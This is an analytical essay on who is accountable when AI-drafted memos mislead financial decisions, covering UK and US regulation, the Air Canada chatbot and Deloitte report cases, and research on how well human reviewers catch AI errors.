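The UK government also wants to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust, according to its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* (2026). A bill that would remove some of the more prescriptive requirements from statute was in the House of Lords in July, Simmons & Simmons reported in its *SMCR+ View* (2026).

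### The Treasury Committee's request and the FCA's answer

Members of Parliament were not satisfied that managers could work this out for themselves. In January 2026, after an inquiry that drew 84 written submissions, the House of Commons Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). The committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach that was not doing enough to manage the risks.

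The committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The guidance would cover the accountability of senior managers, such as the head of lending, for harm caused through AI and the level of assurance the FCA expects from them. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) put the question more simply, as how much managers need to understand about the systems they oversee.

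HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry thought even the existing standard was unduly burdensome, because it held managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand. It also reports the FCA's reply that it was reasonable to expect managers to understand them. The FCA's position seems more convincing. A manager who can't understand a tool well enough to control its risks can decline to use it for loan decisions, and accepting the complaint would give banks a reason to buy systems that nobody there understands.

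Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reported that in April all three institutions rejected the "wait and see" charge and pointed out that existing rules already apply to AI. The FCA had by then promised examples of good and poor practice, which it published on 19 October with 20 short case studies. The examples cover tools that staff use to support decisions, so a memo generator is in scope even if it never sends a letter. But they are illustrative and create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

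According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA says senior managers need not master the technical detail but must know enough to oversee and challenge the AI in their own area, and that it is good practice for them to own its risks from the design stage. The FCA also criticised firms that had deployed tools first and added governance later. That approach left gaps in accountability, with no clear route for challenging decisions when problems appeared, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

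The FCA met the committee's deadline and about half of its request, but the question about assurance is still largely open. The FCA leaves each firm to decide what is proportionate, so the head of lending still doesn't know whether a test on 500 files is enough, or whether two wrong memos in a hundred is too many. *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach* (Brusnahan) reported that the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers and analysts, had asked for clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight". A month after the FCA's examples appeared, Rundle (2026) wrote in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that they did little to clarify what the regulator expects. He advises firms and would naturally like more certainty, but he seems right on this point.

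A fixed number would have drawbacks too. A 2% error rate might be tolerable where an officer checks every debt but unacceptable where nobody does, and managers given a number tend to stop reducing errors once they reach it. The FCA could still have published a worked example of a manager whose steps fell just short. It may eventually have to provide one through an enforcement case, and the first manager would then learn what was required only by facing enforcement action.

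### The American duty to supervise

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the industry-funded body that oversees US brokerage firms. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to maintain a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. The firm must have written procedures, assign each registered employee to a supervisor, and have a qualified principal review its securities transactions. The firm keeps final responsibility, though FINRA can also discipline a supervisor who failed to supervise.

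The rule wouldn't cover the baker's case, because FINRA doesn't regulate bank lending. It would cover a broker who used the same kind of model to summarise a company's accounts and then recommended the shares to a client. If the summary left out a large debt, FINRA would ask whether the firm's procedures dealt with AI-drafted summaries and whether anyone followed them.

FINRA gave generative AI its own section in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, released in December 2025. The most common use it had seen among firms was summarising documents and extracting information from them, which is essentially what the baker's memo does. FINRA said its rules are technologically neutral, so Rule 3110 applies to these tools as it does to any others. It also warned of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Its suggested practices included logging prompts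 and outputs, recording which model version was used and when, and having people review the outputs. These suggestions add no legal requirements.

The logs would help to settle disputes, because a firm can use the prompt, the output and the version number to tell whether the model invented a debt, misread one or received an incomplete file. The FCA and FINRA otherwise take similar approaches. Both apply existing duties to new examples, and neither gives a figure for how much checking is enough. The British regime makes it easier to identify the senior executive responsible, because the firm has already sent the regulator a document naming that person.

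### What the vendor owes

The vendor's model invented the van payments, but the bank must answer to the FCA for the mistake, because the FCA holds firms responsible for the AI they buy as well as the AI they build. Whether the bank can recover its money from the vendor depends on their contract.

Contracts often limit such claims. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece, puts the cap at 12 months of fees but gives no source for the figure. Suppose the bank pays €50,000 a year for the memo tool, and an update causes the model to treat closed loans as open in 300 files. Reopening the files and compensating customers costs €400,000. Under that cap, the bank can recover at most €50,000, and only if it can show that the vendor broke the contract. If customers must check every output under the contract, the vendor will argue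 that the bank should have done so.

The same article warns that insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from standard US general liability policies since January 2026. This probably matters less for faulty analysis, because those policies mainly cover injury and property damage. A bank would rely on professional liability cover for a botched credit analysis.

The baker has no contract with the vendor and so is in an even weaker position. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, so lost Christmas sales would not qualify on their own. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The baker's best claim against the vendor might rest on the SCHUFA argument. If the vendor runs the model and the model's recommendation is effectively the decision, the vendor has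 duties to the baker under the GDPR. People can claim compensation under the GDPR for damage caused by a violation of it.

A bank can do more about this before it signs the contract than afterwards. According to Mondaq, the FCA suggests that firms consider negotiating a right to advance notice of model changes. If the bank had known about the update, it could have rerun its 500 test files that week and perhaps found the problem with the van loans before any customer did.

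### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot is about a reduced bereavement fare at Air Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day he went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

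Moffatt bought tickets there and back for about C$1,640 and applied for the discount within the 90 days. Air Canada refused. When he sent a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and promised to have it updated, but the airline still would not pay.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and sought C$880. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

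Rivers then applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and lost money. The link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline, because Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

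The case may not have involved generative AI, though people often cite it as a ruling on the subject. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is plain enough to be persuasive: a company that gives its customers a statement has made that statement, whatever software wrote it.

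The Moffatt ruling would be of limited help to the baker, who never saw the memo, because Moffatt had read the chatbot's answer and spent money relying on it. The case would fit better if the bank's own chatbot had told the baker that the loan was certain and the baker had then ordered the oven. Rivers also didn't need to ask who at Air Canada had chosen the chatbot, written its answers or failed to test them, because Moffatt had sued only the airline.

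### Deloitte's footnotes

Deloitte Australia's case involved analysis, so it is closer to the memo. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the firm about A$440,000 to review the system, much of it automated, that penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered the review in July 2025, and the department published it on its website.

Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies welfare law, then read the references. One attributed a nonexistent book to a colleague of his, a professor of constitutional law. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. He told the Associated Press that he had found up to 20 errors, including a made-up quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment.

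The department published a corrected version in October 2025, without the invented references and the quotation. This version added a disclosure that part of the work had used tools the department had licensed and hosted, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Both Deloitte and the department maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected.

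Deloitte had to answer to its client for the text it delivered and return some money, even though the client had supplied the AI tool. But the two parties to the contract settled the matter between themselves, and no court ruled on it. Deloitte did not publicly confirm that the model had invented the references, though that is by far the most likely explanation. Neither side named the person who signed off the report or said what that person had checked, so the public did not learn whether a junior analyst had skipped a check, a partner had left no time for one, or nobody had thought of it.

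The refund may also be a poor measure of the harm. Rudge complained that Deloitte had misstated the law to a government that relied on its report. To a jobseeker facing a penalty, that could matter far more than a citation to a nonexistent book, but jobseekers had no part in the settlement. An outsider with the right expertise caught these errors because the report was public, whereas nobody outside the bank will read the baker's memo unless the baker asks for it.

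### The responsibility gap

Both companies answered for the result without anyone having to decide which person was at fault. The philosopher Andreas Matthias thought that with some machines there might be no such person. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he started from the usual view that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing what is happening and being able to influence it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict how it will behave, and an operator can follow the manual. But a machine that keeps learning in use can come to behave in ways neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold them responsible for that behavior, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what the machines do.

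The memo generator fits this description only partly, because a bank's language model usually does not learn from new files between updates. Still, nobody could have predicted that it would misread this baker's van loan, and the engineers who built it may be unable to explain why it did.

The weak point is how much a person has to foresee. The head of lending could not have predicted the van, but could have predicted about 100 faulty memos in 5,000 and chose to use the tool anyway. We routinely hold people responsible on that basis. A haulage company whose drivers work 16-hour shifts can't say which of its lorries will crash, but it knows that some will.

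Institutions can also assign responsibility in advance. Employers have long had to pay for their employees' negligence, even when the employer did nothing wrong. The Senior Managers Regime similarly establishes, before anything fails, who must explain a failure. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguish between who deserves blame and who must give an explanation. A bank can settle the second question by appointing someone, but the appointment doesn't make that person deserve blame.

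### The moral crumple zone

When blame is hard to place, people may assign it to whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, despite having had limited control over what the system did.

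One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the early blame fell on them. A line in the memo that reads "existing debts: van loan, €900 a month" has the same weakness, because an officer in a hurry reads it as what the baker owes when it records only what the model generated.

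The person in the crumple zone may also have done something wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. US safety investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and also that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame, but it's hard to believe she deserved all the criminal liability.

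Elish's evidence comes from a few well-studied accidents, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens. Banks have made it possible, though, by adding a human reviewer wherever AI looks risky. The FCA warns that relying on manual review can create false comfort while the underlying problems remain, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026).

Assigning responsibility in advance can go wrong. Suppose a bank's policy makes the loan officer fully responsible for every memo he or she signs. The assignment is clear and the officer agreed to it, but with 40 files a day it is unfair. The officer has the knowledge to correct a memo and the authority to reject it, but not the time to do either properly. The policy only determines who is blamed for a quota that somebody else set.

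If the manager cuts the load to 18 files, the officer has 25 minutes for each and can reasonably answer for a debt that the statements contradict. The manager answers for the quota, and the head of lending answers for launching the tool with a known error rate. The British regime encourages this division of responsibility because it makes a named senior manager responsible for the process. However, a regulator may take years to bring a case and must first show that the firm broke a rule, while the bank can discipline the officer the next day.

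Some errors will get through even then. Suppose the software that assembled the file had dropped page 31 after years of working perfectly, and the officer spent the full 25 minutes on the remaining pages. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that refusal. The baker still has a right under the GDPR to have the bank correct its record of the van loan, and can then ask the bank to reconsider the application.

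## How well do people catch errors in AI-drafted work?

An officer with 25 minutes and a complete set of statements could find the van loan, but might still miss it. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the 1990s, first in flight simulators. Their results are fairly discouraging, though few of the experiments closely resemble the work of a loan office.

### Following a wrong memo and trusting an incomplete one

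Someone who follows wrong advice makes an error of commission. For example, the memo lists a repaid van loan as outstanding, and the officer refuses the baker's application because of it. Someone who misses a problem because the AI's output doesn't mention it makes an error of omission. If the memo leaves out an overdraft and the officer doesn't check for one, the bank may lend to a baker who can't afford the repayments.

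Omissions are harder to catch. An officer who checks each claim in the memo against the file will eventually find the error about the van loan, but will never find the overdraft this way, because the memo doesn't mention it. To find it, the officer has to read the statements from the beginning, which is the work the bank bought the memo tool to save.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment. Eighty student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and half had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The students without it did better, because those who had it missed events it did not flag and followed its recommendations when accurate instruments contradicted them. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics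 Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), their response rate was far below that of the instruments-only group.

Professional pilots made the same two kinds of error as the students. Mosier, Skitka and Heers presented pilots with airline-style automation failures and varied how accountable they were for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and it may only mean that careful pilots also feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" cues that had never appeared. Similarly, when a bank investigates a bad loan by interviewing the officer, the officer may sincerely recall a check that never happened.

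In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events (errors of omission) and to follow wrong instructions (errors of commission). Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A plausible reason is that a warning can make people doubt what is on the screen without telling them where to look for missing information.

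### Good prose and real page numbers

A language model generates a page of reasons with references, rather than the short instruction a flight computer gives. Readers often judge such a page by how orderly the argument is, how specific the figures are and whether it cites anything. These are reasonable clues in human work, because a colleague who hasn't read the file will struggle to fake them, but a model can generate them whether or not the facts are right. *The Verification Gap*, an article on AI use among medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, describes invented references with authentic-looking authors and journals, in prose as fluent as the accurate parts. Deloitte's client apparently noticed nothing wrong until an academic who knew one of the supposed authors read the footnotes.

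Genuine citations can also mislead. Suppose the baker's memo cites page 7 of the statements for the van loan. The officer opens page 7 and finds a €900 payment to the finance company in January. The figure matches, but the memo is wrong because the payments stopped in March. To discover this, the officer has to read on to page 31 and notice that no further payments follow. That might take several minutes, compared with twenty seconds to check the citation. A review of AI in medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer more to a machine's output as it becomes harder to verify independently.

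The best-known evidence on polished but wrong work comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. The study used the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 available in April 2023. About half the consultants worked on tasks that suited the model, such as devising and marketing a new shoe. In this group, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers.

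The other 373 consultants received a problem that the researchers had designed for GPT-4 to get wrong without careful guidance. They had to advise a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. Their spreadsheet looked complete, but details in their interview notes changed the answer.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
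| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 60% | 26 minutes |

The consultants who had received an overview of prompting did worst, though the difference between the two AI groups was only weakly significant. The overview may have made them trust the tool more, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

Graders who had not been told the right answer then scored how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was, from 1 to 10. AI users who chose the wrong brand scored about 7 in the published estimates, and consultants who chose the right brand without AI averaged just under 6. The comparison is rough because only 105 people across all three groups got the answer wrong, but a manager who judged these recommendations by their reasoning alone might well have preferred the wrong ones.

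However, the graders were not trying to find errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent text worsens automation bias, but says the studies it covers did not test this directly. A direct test would give reviewers the same wrong claim in smooth prose and in a bare table, and compare how many noticed the error in each format.

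### Doctors with deliberately flawed advice

The BCG result depends on what GPT-4 happened to get wrong in 2023. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, avoided this problem by planting errors in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

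The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

Those averages cover all six cases, including the three without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the doctors with flawed advice would have got about 62% of the other three right. That isn't quite a catch rate, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and doctors who never opened the advice couldn't have caught errors in it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it compares the effects of wrong and right advice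 but can't show whether the doctors would have done better with none.

Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. The researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

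| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested them only on those cases would have learned little about who could read mammograms well without it. Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

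Looking up the date of a final loan payment is easier than reading a mammogram, which takes difficult visual judgement. An officer who opens the right page should therefore do better than these radiologists, but the experiment is less informative about whether the officer will open it.

### When a person and a model do better together

A bank may want to know both whether the memo improves the officer's decisions and whether those decisions are better than the model's own. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

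In the average experiment, people working with AI did 0.64 better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, combining them added 0.46 to what people could do alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person took 0.54 off what the AI could do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks:

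| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Participants were 55% accurate at spotting fake reviews, barely better than chance, so they had little basis for choosing between their own opinion and the AI's.

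Doctors have also failed to benefit from a model that outperformed them. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model probably relied on it too little, though they might have relied on it too much if it had been worse.

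This is evidence against assuming that a human reviewer always improves a decision. It applies less clearly to memos, because the experiments ended before most research on language models began and mainly involved choosing from a fixed set of answers. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 on such decisions but gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, though the gain was not statistically significant. A memo involves both kinds of task, because the officer can edit the text before choosing an outcome.

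Most of the experiments also gave people no chance to learn in which situations the AI was unreliable. A reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with a positive effect when participants also received this feedback, and with a negative effect when they didn't.

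Loan officers get only half of that feedback. An officer may hear about it if the bank lends to the baker and the baker defaults. But if the bank refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether the baker would have repaid, so an officer who wrongly refuses a hundred people because of debts that don't exist may never learn of the mistakes.

### What lenders and auditors have shown

Very few experiments have tested how well loan officers, financial analysts, auditors or advisers catch errors in AI-drafted text. The lending studies mostly use algorithms that predict default, and several of the other studies address a related question.

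The most useful evidence is a field experiment on loan evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), which Lu discusses in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was very accurate. Evaluators improved the results by correcting a fairly small number of its mistakes, but they made decisions worse when they disagreed with it too often. Evaluators who could also see the main factors behind each recommendation did not overrule the algorithm much more often, but they chose better which recommendations to overrule, especially when those factors seemed inconsistent with one another. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without significantly increasing the number of bad loans.

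The baker's memo might contain the same sort of clue. If it lists a €900 van payment but also shows that monthly outgoings fell by about €900 in April, the officer has a good reason to open the statements. The officer would find it harder to doubt a memo that left out the fall.

Two related studies suggest that people contribute most when they have more information. In a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators made better decisions when they had both a lot of information and explanations from the algorithm. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a technology company that lends to small businesses, where officers made the final decisions after seeing an AI recommendation. Compared with what the AI's recommendations would have earned, the officers added more profit on loans that involved more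 "soft" information, the kind that doesn't fit neatly into a form, and less where their own interests conflicted with the lender's. Because the study analyzed past loans, other differences between the loans may explain part of this result, but the setting is close to the baker's.

A radiology study offers some support for this. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while information about the patient's context did. Similarly, calling the baker about last year's roadworks might be more useful than rereading the memo.

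Financial incentives affect whether reviewers look at all. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of loan default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A loan officer with a daily quota might similarly prefer not to look for problems in an AI-drafted document.

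There is even less evidence from auditing. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which auditors had a data analysis with a warning sign of fraud. Of those who had developed the analysis themselves, 54% asked for more work, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. No AI was involved, but an officer who reads an AI-drafted memo also inherits an analysis. Auditors can also be too suspicious, and Gies Business (2026) reports two experiments that tried to make them more willing to use AI-supported advice. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, by Holmstrom and Peters, proposes experiments that address drafted work more directly.

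In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with a large European savings bank to test whether customers benefit when a person takes part in AI-based investment advice, which is a different question from whether the adviser notices a wrong figure. The most relevant trial may be *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, which Su registered in 2025. It was designed to give randomly chosen loan officers an assistant built from general AI models and their bank's own lending data. The trial was due to run until the end of September 2026 and seems to have no published results yet.

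### Law students with 55-page debt files

Until such results appear, the closest substitute comes from a court. When a debt collector sues and the debtor doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the collector by default, but staff must first check the paperwork. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County to build an assistant for this task. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to assess whether a file meets each of seven legal requirements, and quotes the passages it relied on so the reader can check them.

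The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student had 12 cases to review and up to ten minutes for each. The files averaged about 55 pages. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time.

For one requirement, students had to find the date of the debtor's last payment and work out whether the claim was too old, almost the same check as in the van loan. Students working alone judged this correctly 78% of the time, compared with 88% for those with the assistant. Errors about the balance of the debt fell by 62%. Quotations from the file probably helped, because students could confirm a date faster than they could find it.

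The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. Students who used it matched or beat its accuracy on six of the seven, mostly by one to three points, whereas the pattern in the meta-analysis would have predicted lower accuracy with a person added. The students' margins over the assistant are too small to be statistically convincing, but they suggest that the students weren't copying the assistant's answers. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few that students without it would have avoided.

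The sample included few defective files. Students with the assistant found 63% of the 19 defects under the address requirement, and those without it found 68%, a difference of one case. On whether the collector had asked for more money than it originally claimed, students with the assistant found 94% of 18 defects and those without it found 61%. Most of the overall gain came from students no longer rejecting good paperwork.

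The court's own record was worse than either group's. Its staff spend about four minutes on a case. The court had granted all 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, although six had defects that should have ruled out judgment. People reviewing documents without AI also miss a great deal, so a bank should compare its AI-assisted officers with how its officers performed before, at the speed they actually worked.

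### How much carries over to a bank today

The BCG consultants used a model from April 2023, and newer models might well solve the brand problem unaided. The 84.5% and 60% figures therefore can't be used to predict how often a current memo will mislead an officer. The experiments with planted errors are more useful today because they measured how people respond when a mistake is present. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make the officer more likely to notice the ones that remain.

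Studies that plant errors may not reflect everyday work because they plant so many. Qazi and colleagues made half of the recommendations wrong, and Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 wrong after the first ten. A bank would withdraw a memo tool with an error rate close to that. Participants who see several bad answers in an hour may become suspicious, whereas an officer may go weeks without seeing one. On the other hand, the doctors and radiologists in these studies had no real patients and faced no complaints, so they may have had less reason to be careful than someone who signs off on real decisions.

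Reviewers' skills can also change over months, which a one-day experiment won't reveal. Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse at spotting*, reports on a colonoscopy study in which doctors who had been introduced to AI tools detected fewer abnormalities once the tools were unavailable. If loan officers lose practice at reading statements in the same way, giving them a good AI tool may make them worse reviewers.

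A single catch rate for bank officers is hard to defend. In other professions, the share of errors caught ranges from about 20% for inexperienced radiologists to most of them for law students who had quotations in front of them. An officer checking the baker's memo would probably be closer to the students if given time and linked documents, but might be closer to the radiologists with 40 files a day to review.

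### Fewer errors, weaker review

Suppose a bank drafts 1,000 memos with AI and 50 contain a material error, meaning one that could change the decision. Reviewers catch 60% of these errors, so 20 get through. The bank then buys a better model that makes only 10 material errors per 1,000 memos. Because reviewers now rarely see a mistake, they become less alert and catch just 30%, so seven errors get through.

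errors that get through = memos × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The customers are better off, because seven wrong memos get through instead of 20, even though the reviewers are half as effective. Without any reviewers, the bank would have let through only ten. A manager who tracks complaints or bad decisions would see steady improvement and conclude that the whole process, including the review, was working well.

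This example assumes that reviewers' attention declines, and Dell’Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives a reason to expect that. In his model, people have less incentive to make an effort as the AI improves, so a better AI can produce a worse combined result. He tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, and found that those with the better AI made less accurate assessments than those with a weaker one. The bank in the example avoids a worse combined result because its new model improved by more than its reviewers declined.

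It may not stay lucky. Suppose an update to the better model brings back the old error rate.

| | Old model | Better model | Better model after a bad update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memos with a material error | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Share caught | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 30 | 3 | 15 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 7 | 35 |

The bank now has 35 wrong memos, compared with 20 at the same error rate when its reviewers were alert. The reviewers had already become less alert while the figures were improving, but this did little harm until the model got worse.

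Reviewers also introduce errors into correct memos. If they wrongly alter 2% of those memos, review of the old model's work removes 30 errors and adds 19, while review of the better model's work removes three and adds about 20. If every error counts equally, the bank would do better to leave the better model's memos alone unless its reviewers wrongly altered fewer than about 0.3% of the correct ones. This is one way a person can worsen a stronger machine's results, as happened in many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. It also fits the finding that loan evaluators did harm when they disagreed too often.

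The override rate is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors, as it was of the memo's influence. Excluding memos that reviewers wrongly altered, it falls from 3% to 0.3% with the better model, but it would have fallen to 0.6% even if reviewers had stayed as alert as before.

The bank needs to estimate the error rate in the memos and the share of errors that officers catch. To estimate the error rate, someone can fully recheck a random sample of memos before the officers see them, although at ten errors per 1,000 memos, a sample of 100 would contain only one on average. To estimate the share caught, the bank can plant known errors, as Qazi and colleagues did, and remove them before any customer is affected. If officers caught 12 of 40 planted errors, the estimate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45%.

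The catch rate could fall even if officers were still paying attention, because a better model may have eliminated the easy mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point, and left harder ones like the van loan. To tell whether inattention or harder errors explain the drop, the bank has to plant errors of the same difficulty before and after it changes the model.

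## What makes a sign-off a real review?

A sign-off can take a second, as it did when the loan officer clicked "decline" on the baker's memo. That click was a review only if the officer could have found the mistake about the van loan and was free to act on it. Both depend largely on what the bank arranged before the officer opened the file.

### Five conditions

| Condition | The officer lacks it if | What the bank could show an auditor |
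|---|---|---|
| Competence | The officer can't read a sole trader's accounts | The officer's results on test files with known answers |
| Access to sources | The memo arrives without the statements | Links from each claim to the page behind it |
| Time | 40 files arrive every day | Hours available, next to hours needed |
| Authority to refuse | Only a manager can overrule the memo | Memos the officer rejected without asking anyone |
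| No penalty for refusing | A rejected memo counts against the officer's quota | The targets and bonuses the bank sets for reviewers |

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for missing another. An experienced officer who has the statements but only 11 minutes for each file will still skip most of the pages. An officer who has an hour but no statements can check only the memo's arithmetic.

A sign-off process can penalize refusal without anyone intending it, which makes the penalty easy to overlook. For example, accepting a memo may take one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation and a manager's approval. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) notes that some American public agencies have such rules for staff who overrule an algorithm. The rules have a purpose, since people often overrule algorithms wrongly, but they make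 it easier to agree even when the algorithm is wrong. A fairer rule would require a short reason for either decision and count a rejected memo as completed work.

The officer also needs a way to say that the file doesn't settle the matter. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people who could consult a language model almost stopped admitting ignorance, even though its advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants followed the advice less often and got more answers right, but they were still far less willing to say "I don't know" than people without AI. A screen that offers only "approve" and "decline" probably makes this worse, and a third button, "can't tell from this file", would be easy to add.

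### The case against relying on human oversight

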